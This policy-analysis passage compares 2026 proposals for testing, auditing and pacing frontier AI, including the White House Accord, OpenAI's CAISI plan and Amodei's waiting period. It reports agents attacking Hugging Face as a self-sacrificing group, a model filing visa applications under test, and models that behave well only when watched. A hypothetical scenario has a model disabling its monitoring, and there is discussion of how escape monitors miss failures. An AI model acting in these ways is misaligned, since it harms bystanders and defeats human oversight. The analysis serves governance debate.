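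On 14 July, about three weeks after Google released its paper, Hassabis, then still chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would also be funded by industry, overseen by the federal government and modelled on FINRA, but his plan is much stricter. The body would develop its own tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

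Hassabis wants the tests to cover deception and attempts to get around safeguards, as well as dangerous knowledge. Eventually the body would write tests that developers couldn't see in advance, so that a company couldn't train its model to do well on known questions. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) treated the plan as a personal manifesto, and reported that Hassabis wanted a majority of independent board members and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. He doesn't mention the FARO. His plan is best read as a more demanding version of Google's idea, and Google has not necessarily accepted the compulsory test in his plan's last stage. The last stage in Google's paper is a possible requirement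 for outside audits against common standards.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also oversee the new body. Fortune said this was because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations. That seems too strong, because Google's examples include a body that writes rules for the electricity grid under a different federal commission. But each arrangement has its own legal basis, and Congress would probably have to provide one for a compulsory test of AI models.

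FINRA is a stricter model than Google's first phase suggests, since it can fine brokers and bar them from the business. It also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm provides much of its budget. A frontier AI body might have only half a dozen members. If five companies shared the cost equally, one could cut the body's funding by a fifth by leaving in protest.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they worry about companies funding their own evaluators. The closest comparison they draw is with credit rating, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. That arrangement badly damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to protect itself by giving public representatives a majority on its board, though critics say those members can gradually acquire conflicts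 of interest too.

Nguyen and her colleagues propose that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means. The companies would sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations.

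They also point out that a test of a frontier model, unlike FINRA's examination of a stockbroker, might produce national security secrets, such as a new way to attack a power grid. A body that could examine every company's unreleased models would be one of the most valuable targets in the world for foreign spies.

### OpenAI's testing without a veto

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, OpenAI wrote that the job of CAISI, the government's testing centre, should be to evaluate models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. The policy agenda they read, dated 3 June (OpenAI, 2026), does not address the question.

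Testing would be compulsory for the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The developer would then decide whether to release it, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Other assessors, certified by CAISI, would periodically examine what a release test might miss, such as powerful models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Every large developer would also need an annual outside audit, which OpenAI counts among the core elements that state laws should share.

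If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI worries that a slow or understaffed agency could otherwise hold up the whole industry. But under this rule, a staff shortage would weaken the safety check instead of delaying the product. If CAISI received eight models and could finish only four evaluations in the time allowed, the other four models could be released without a completed evaluation. OpenAI wants Congress to fund the centre properly first, with competitive pay and secure computers for classified work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) still objected that the blueprint reads like a list of duties but is actually a sequence, and that its most important requirements depend on steps OpenAI hasn't spelled out.

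OpenAI argues that democratic governments, rather than individual companies, should decide the pace of AI. Yet its blueprint would leave each developer the final say over its own releases, which is a little odd. The company's answer seems to be that CAISI would give elected officials the information they need to make stricter rules later, and that a single gatekeeper is a poor substitute for several sources of expertise. A bad public report could also embarrass a developer and worry its customers. The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems, but as written, the rule requires only that a model has been evaluated, so agencies might still be able to use one with alarming results.

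CAISI has no veto, so it depends on its reputation, which has come under strain. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about a government rulebook they couldn't read. Without seeing the standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials have applied it fairly.

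Altman's plan for other countries gives the tester more leverage. In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he called for an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Those that refused could lose access to the best models. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. He now wants access to AI to depend on following international rules, although his company opposes a government approval requirement in the United States.

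### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal was stricter in one respect than any of the 2026 plans, because a new regulator would control both the data centres used for training and the deployment of the finished models. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs, and licensing would include outside testing. Microsoft also adapted the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Its version, KY3C, would require companies to know their cloud, their customers and their content.

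Microsoft's leaders have said less about institutions in 2026. Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", Nadella publicly praised Hassabis's plan, and Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation. They seem to want clear federal rules of some kind, but it is unclear from these remarks whether Microsoft still wants licences.

### How far the plans agree

| Plan | Who checks | When | Against what standard | After a bad result |
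|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | Regularly, with risk reports every six months | Four catastrophic risks | Fines; possibly a ban on further releases or limits on current models |
| Google, 2026 | The developer, then an audit firm | Attestation before a major release; audit once a year | The developer's own framework, later common standards | The developer can correct problems; no stated power to block |
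| Hassabis, 2026 | A standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Up to 30 days before release | Regularly updated benchmarks, later including hidden tests | Nothing binding at first; later, no US release |
| OpenAI, 2026 | CAISI and certified assessors | Before release, with periodic assessments | Severe risks, including loss of control | CAISI recommends changes; the developer decides |
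| Microsoft, 2023 | A licensing body | Before deployment; data centres licensed for training | Licence conditions | No licence |

Axios wrote in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all proposed bodies that could limit access to systems that are too dangerous. In Altman's case this applies only to the international forum, because six weeks earlier OpenAI had ruled out such a power for CAISI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's framework "excellent" and described the agreement more carefully, saying that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. A company could accept such testing and standards and still insist on making the final decision itself.

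Some members of Congress want to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop unsafe models.

### What a test can show, and who could run it

All of these plans assume that someone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Testers can measure some abilities fairly well, such as finding flaws in software or answering expert questions about viruses. A good score shows that the model has the ability, but a poor score doesn't prove that it lacks it, because a better prompt or better tools might have raised the score.

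Safeguards are harder still to test, because the tester is looking for rare failures. Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. Using a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If attackers then sent a million such requests, as many as 300 could succeed. This estimate assumes the attackers' requests resemble the tester's, but a determined attacker will look for requests the tester didn't think of.

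Loss of control poses a different problem, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. This is presumably why Hassabis wants tests for deception and models that reason in human-readable text. It is also a good reason to embed evaluators in the company, where they can watch how a model behaves in ordinary work.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models soon reach top scores on existing benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate describes a system at one moment, though the developer keeps changing it. They propose that the new body certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and openly admit that early verdicts are provisional. This partly supports Google's emphasis on process, but continuous monitoring demands much more than a yearly review of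 prepared documents.

The supply of assessors is another weak point. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, although it would give developers only six months to start using independent evaluators. Random assignment needs a decent number of evaluators, because with only two qualified organisations a developer could get to know both very well. The established audit firms Google proposes are plentiful, but most of their experience is in checking procedures and accounts.

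The companies want to build the profession with public or pooled money. Anthropic and OpenAI both want the government to fund new evaluation organisations and set standards for them. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have government do the work first and hand it to private assessors only gradually, as a healthy market develops. Even then, the group argues, government would have to approve the assessors and keep the authority to act when they fail. Starting with government makes more sense while assessors are scarce, provided it can hire enough of the few qualified people.

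California may provide some early evidence. Its SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law will influence AI policy well beyond its borders.

### Liability alongside approval

Tests will miss some problems, so it matters who is liable when a model that passed them causes harm. Some industries ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it meets the official requirements. Anthropic rejects this. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company. A company would be responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, with the blame divided according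 to fault.

Suppose a law requires tests for Anthropic's four dangers, and a model passes them all. A hospital then uses the model, which recommends the wrong doses because of a flaw the developer knew about and ignored. With a safe harbour, the patients might have no claim against the developer, because it had done everything the law required. Under Amodei's approach, a court could still ask whether a careful company would have fixed the flaw. American courts generally already treat compliance as evidence of care but not proof of it.

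Amodei also disagrees that liability is enough. Liability probably does deter carelessness in the case of ordinary accidents, as Zuckerberg argues, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the loss, so they have too little reason to guard against disasters of that size. Lawsuits also come after the harm, when money may be of little use to the victims. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

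OpenAI takes a similar position, but its objection is to "blanket safe harbors" in liability rules, which leaves room for narrower ones. A company might, for instance, accept full responsibility for a catastrophe but ask for protection from lawsuits over a risk that CAISI had examined and judged acceptable. This protection would give developers a reason to cooperate with the testers, but victims would bear the losses when CAISI made a mistake.

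## Voluntary commitments and release without prior review

Zuckerberg accepts that the government should see powerful models early, but he does not accept that it should be able to hold back their release. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang hold much the same view. On 29 September 2026, all three signed a short agreement under which AI companies arrange their own checks. Amodei also signed it, although he wants a law as well.

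### Meta's offer to the government

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg proposes that developers lend the government engineers and give it checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Officials could use the unfinished model to find and fix flaws in, say, the software that runs the electricity grid before the finished model reached the public.

This could give officials more warning than a test just before release. If a training run takes four months and the developer hands over a copy at the halfway point, officials have two months to prepare, compared with up to 30 days under Hassabis's plan. But a half-trained model is a poor guide to the finished one, because late in training developers often teach a model to use tools and work alone for hours, and they add many of the safeguards then too. Each extra copy of the weights also increases the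 risk that a spy will steal them.

Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review period mainly because he thinks a delay of even a month could let foreign developers overtake American ones. He would rather have officials and companies work things out case by case. He concedes that when an American developer is more than a few months ahead, taking longer over new risks may be safer. He also accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage" in using a new system, which presumably means the public would sometimes have to wait.

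To guard against biological and chemical weapons, he would have the government control physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approve new treatments faster. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he would change course if harmful cases started to appear. Waiting for such cases is reasonable when a danger grows gradually, but much less so when the first case could be an epidemic. The past record also comes from a time when would-be attackers needed expertise that a capable model might now supply.

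Meta's independent directors approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them, and Zuckerberg suggests that something similar could work across the industry. He doesn't say what happens if the directors find that a model falls short, or whether they must finish their review before its release. Meta has gone back to releasing open weights, and a review that came after such a release would be too late to undo it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported plans to open a model called Muse Glimmer and then a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him.

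Zuckerberg argued in his September post on X that, besides the threat of lawsuits, developers have a commercial reason to be careful, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. He wrote that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without first calling on everyone else to do the same. Meta also uses outside evaluators in several areas, and he thinks other developers can "just do this too".

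The Muse delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a law. It would be stronger evidence if Meta had been ahead of its rivals and had risked losing its lead. The argument about customers also applies only to failures that customers notice and dislike. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Customers might even like an agent that broke into a stranger's computer to finish their work, at least until someone discovered the break-in.

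Liability is supposed to protect bystanders, but it is unclear how well it would. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it isn't clear which laws apply. This unpredictability may make a company more careful, or it may lead the company to take risks in the hope that a court won't hold it liable.

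### Nvidia and the White House

Huang has focused more on attitudes toward AI than on institutions. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that predictions of doom were scaring people away from the investment that would make AI safer. At the White House in September, he said he saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and described the developers as moving together.

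Huang is right that better technology can make AI safer. Researchers use AI to look for flaws in other AI systems, and a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. But safety and speed conflict when a model is ready to sell and the testers want another month. In these remarks, Huang does not say who should decide then. His position is also easier for Nvidia to take than for the other companies, because Nvidia earns nearly all its money from chips and has less to lose from checks on frontier models.

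Trump gave his own reasons at the same event, saying that models are so complex that it's very hard for an outsider to get into them, according to Duball. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who used AI for harm. Earlier that day he had promised not to "stifle" the technology, Basu reported.

Complexity is a weak argument for leaving the job to the developers, because they don't fully understand their models either. It is also hard to reconcile with the agreement Trump had just signed, which relies on outside auditors. Law enforcement is a better answer, at least when a criminal is using the model. It is less clear whom the FBI would arrest when a model breaks into a computer by itself, since the main federal hacking law punishes people who break in intentionally. A class action against OpenAI over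 the Hugging Face attack may settle part of this question under California law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

Sacks, whose objections to new rules include their cost to smaller companies, treated the September agreement as the solution. He wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In the spring, he had managed only to delay an executive order on frontier models, which Trump signed on 2 June without a public ceremony. PPC Land described the order's main mechanism as a voluntary review before release, introduced 17 months after Trump revoked Biden's mandatory scheme. Under the order, the government defines which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers agree with officials on who gets early access.

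Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order as an important step. Others worried that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, quotes one assessment that Sacks won the delay but lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

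The administration is therefore less hands-off than its statements suggest. That same summer, officials restricted or delayed access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a new law. Companies may prefer this to a statute while officials are friendly. But a developer contacted by the White House has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal, and officials could treat a rival differently.

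### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The agreement of 29 September is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and also the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg signed for their companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that each company should have:

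1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal audit team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
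4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

To test a control meant to raise an alarm whenever an agent tries to leave its test environment, the internal audit team might stage 50 escapes and find that three raised no alarm. The outside auditor would repeat the test with escapes it designed itself, and the directors would ask why the company hadn't fixed the gap.

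Large companies already check their accounts in much this way. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made listed companies assess their financial controls and put independent directors in charge of hiring the outside auditor. The law also limits the other work auditors can do for the same client, created a body to inspect auditors, and makes executives who knowingly certify false accounts liable to prison. The Accord adopts similar layers of checks, but no law enforces them.

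Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A company that breaks it risks embarrassment, the anger of the White House and perhaps the loss of some customers, but the Accord itself carries no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could conceivably step in, because it can punish companies that deceive consumers and has done so over broken privacy promises. Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with AI problems, but within a week he had put its chairman in the leadership of a new AI task force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls, but much easier to prove that it had missed a promised deadline for hiring an auditor.

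The Accord set no dates at signing, named no enforcer, and gave nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that companies appeared free to pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying the companies would be "policing each other", but none of the Accord's four layers gives one company a right to inspect another. The companies agreed only to meet regularly and work out common standards.

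The Accord also leaves unclear who counts as independent. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements for assessors. A company that gave a team of experts full access would keep its promise, but so would one that hired the firm that designed its controls, asked it to look at only some of them, and received a favourable report.

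On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. The companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce technical controls, and minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

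These dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The directors could hold their first review on 31 January with new standards and no completed audit. Still, anyone can now check whether six companies have hired auditors by 31 December, which was not possible in September.

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, has also begun to ask for information. Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But a task force in the executive branch can't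 create legal duties or fines by itself.

The companies have had little to comply with so far, since the first deadlines fall at the end of December. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, and Meta was using outside evaluators before it signed. The companies' earlier promises provide better evidence of compliance.

### How earlier promises have held up

In July 2023, seven companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nvidia and others joined later, bringing the total to 16 companies. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average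 was 53%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. The 11 companies may therefore have protected their weights, but outsiders had no way to tell whether they had kept the promise.

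Vague wording in voluntary commitments also causes disputes. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to millions of people in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation only some weeks later. Critics accused Google of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that the first release was experimental. No independent body existed to decide whether the commitments covered an "experimental" release.

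Anthropic's dealings with METR are a somewhat more encouraging case. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

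Anthropic deserves some credit for showing a critic material it kept from everyone else and letting the critic publish a harsh verdict, when no law made it do either. But METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic gets weaker as models become more capable, and the company is not legally required to improve its methods before it trains its next model.

OpenAI's relations with the same evaluator, METR, were much worse. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with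 METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the Associated Press, the three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. A developer needs rules about secrets, and an employee can break them while working with an evaluator. But even on OpenAI's account, the company being evaluated decided what counted as helping the evaluator and what counted as leaking to it, and then punished those it judged to have leaked. The next researcher with bad news for an auditor may keep quiet. The Accord's four layers depend on such people speaking up but don't protect them.

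Staff can also report problems to the right people and be ignored. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives pressing for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The Accord's remedy is to have auditors report to independent directors as well as managers. That might have helped if the directors had been willing to overrule the executives during a race to release.

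### Promises first, law later

Voluntary rules can be adopted faster than laws. Six companies and the White House agreed on the Accord's first deadlines within nine weeks, while Congress has spent years discussing frontier AI without passing a law about it. Detailed laws can also go out of date. In September, less than two years after a House task force published its report on AI, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made the report's proposals obsolete.

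Voluntary measures can also show lawmakers what works. Several developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily from 2023 onwards, and California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The Accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the agreement a start. Amodei has argued that strict rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, so he disagrees with this approach largely over whether the time for experiments has passed.

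However, a company can drop a voluntary promise as quickly as it can improve one, and may be most tempted to drop it when keeping it starts to cost money. Voluntary rules also don't cover companies that decline to join, as Microsoft did. A law could keep the technical details flexible if Congress required an independent audit and let an agency revise the tests every few months.

Companies have a reason to volunteer less if they expect the government to make today's voluntary practices compulsory. People who worried about Trump's June order feared that this would happen, while defenders of voluntary rules offer the same prospect as reassurance. Politicians may also lose interest in a law once an agreement exists, especially if they see it the way Sacks does.

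### One disputed warning under four systems

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can work alone for weeks, far longer than any model on sale, and plans to launch it in 21 days. An outside tester gives the model 200 tasks that would be easier if it switched off its monitoring, and it does so in six. The tester wants two more months to investigate. The developer replies that the tasks were artificial and that the model probably detected the test. The developer then runs another 200 tasks, which are more realistic, and finds no sabotage.

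The second result doesn't disprove the first because, by the rule of three, no failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 1.5%. Six odd results in artificial tasks may be weak evidence of how the model would behave in an office, so the tester can't be sure either, and both sides could be arguing in good faith.

Under the Accord, the finding goes to the company's internal auditors and the board committee. The directors must make sure the company fixes any problems, but the dispute is about whether there is one. They could delay the launch, pay for a second opinion or accept the developer's rerun, and the Accord has no rule for choosing among these. The tester's contract determines whether it can warn the public. Officials on the task force might hear about the dispute and pressure the company, though they couldn't point to any test it had failed. If the directors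 side with the developer, customers get the model in three weeks.

Under Meta's proposal, officials have already used partly trained copies of the model to repair critical systems. That would limit the damage if the model later tried to break into a power company, but it wouldn't show whether the model was likely to try. The directors compare the model with safety criteria they approved earlier. If the criteria allow sabotage in up to 5% of trials, the model passes with six out of 200. Zuckerberg's own reasoning would support spending two months on the tester's concerns if the developer had a six-month lead, but would favour release if the lead were only three weeks, even though the warning is identical. Once the developer had published the weights, it could not withdraw the model, even if the tester turned out to be right.

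The developer would submit a statement to the FARO, the certification body Google proposes, that it had followed its own safety framework and applied suitable testing standards. That statement could be true even if the framework does not cover models that disable their monitoring, and Google's proposed capability standard also omits loss of control. The model would then go on sale. The annual audit might come eight months later, and the auditor might find the tester's report, if entitled to see it. The developer could then offer a plan to correct the problem before the report went to the FARO in confidence. The FARO might eventually write a better standard for all developers, which would help with later models.

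Anthropic's framework wouldn't necessarily prevent the launch either, since it doesn't require approval in advance. But if the tester is the company's independent evaluator, it can publish its objections. If it found a significant catastrophic risk even with safeguards in place, the agency would have grounds to act whether or not the developer agreed. If the evaluator felt unable to go that far, it could say that it had too little time, which could also be grounds for action. The agency might then ask a court to restrict the model, or in an emergency restrict it first and defend the order before a judge afterwards. The judge would have to weigh six failures in one set of 200 tasks against none in another. If the restrictions stayed in force during the case and the tester proved wrong, customers would have gone without a safe and useful model until the case ended.

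## Limits on the speed of AI development

Tests and audits examine one model, or one company's procedures, and do not limit how fast AI advances. A company could pass every test that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has proposed and start training a far more capable model the next day. Pacing would slow AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work could keep up.

A pause would stop development, at least temporarily. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Pacing would let a company keep training stronger models but might require it to wait before using them for certain purposes. The distinction is less clear when a rule allows further progress only with better safeguards, because a company that can't meet the condition has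 to stop until it can.

### Amodei's argument for more time

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI, and because of the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. He was alarmed that misaligned agents had acted as a devoted group, some sacrificing themselves so that the group could succeed. If capabilities grow faster than alignment improves, the same kind of behaviour will do more damage each time it happens.

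Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can watch them go wrong and test remedies. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

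Researchers clearly have more to study now than they did in 2023. It is less clear that a year or two would be enough, and a rule that slows capability research doesn't by itself make anyone do more safety research. Amodei also wants time for public debate. That would be useful even if alignment research went badly, since most institutions, governments included, can't keep up with AI, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

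He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, developers would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether a company was keeping its promises about pace. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

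### A 60- to 90-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei added a specific speed limit. He described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs that developers have used AI for over many years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far.

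To draw a line between the two, Amodei suggested that for perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, it shouldn't be allowed to use that model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished such a model on 1 March would have to keep using its previous model for capability research until 30 April. In the meantime, it could still sell the new model or use it to study safety. Amodei likened the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

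Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this very inadequate and compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a precipice. He calculated that the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if six more generations of Claude separated today's models from one that nobody could stop and all progress ceased during each wait.

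Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers would keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. For example, if a company produced a new version every 30 days and each version made research 10% faster, a 60-day wait would leave researchers two versions behind, working at 1 ÷ 1.1² = 83% of the speed they could have reached without the wait.

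Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This doesn't independently confirm the other estimate, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. He also says the uncertainty is large, and he generously assumes that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

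On these estimates, the proposed wait would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The 60-day estimate works out to about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, and at that rate a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because the 14-day wait yields about 2.6 days of delay per day and the return seems to shrink as the wait grows. An agency with the power Amodei describes could impose such a wait. The initial wait he proposes is therefore too short for his purpose, but the design of his proposal may still be adequate.

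Some critics think no wait of this kind would be enough. Lifland believes many years of slowdown are necessary and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate with China. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also calls for a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If he is right, even a good law might come too late. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

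### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI exceeds human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

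They also want a limit because even a perfectly aligned system might be a problem. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose an AI system runs a country's economy well and its actual goal is to obey the citizens. If nobody can follow its reasoning, better alignment training wouldn't help the citizens tell which of its recommendations they would reject if they understood them.

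OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, where lower is better. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

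OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the quality of the predictions is a good guide to the pace of progress. He also published OpenAI's scores, measured on the company's internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithms are natural.

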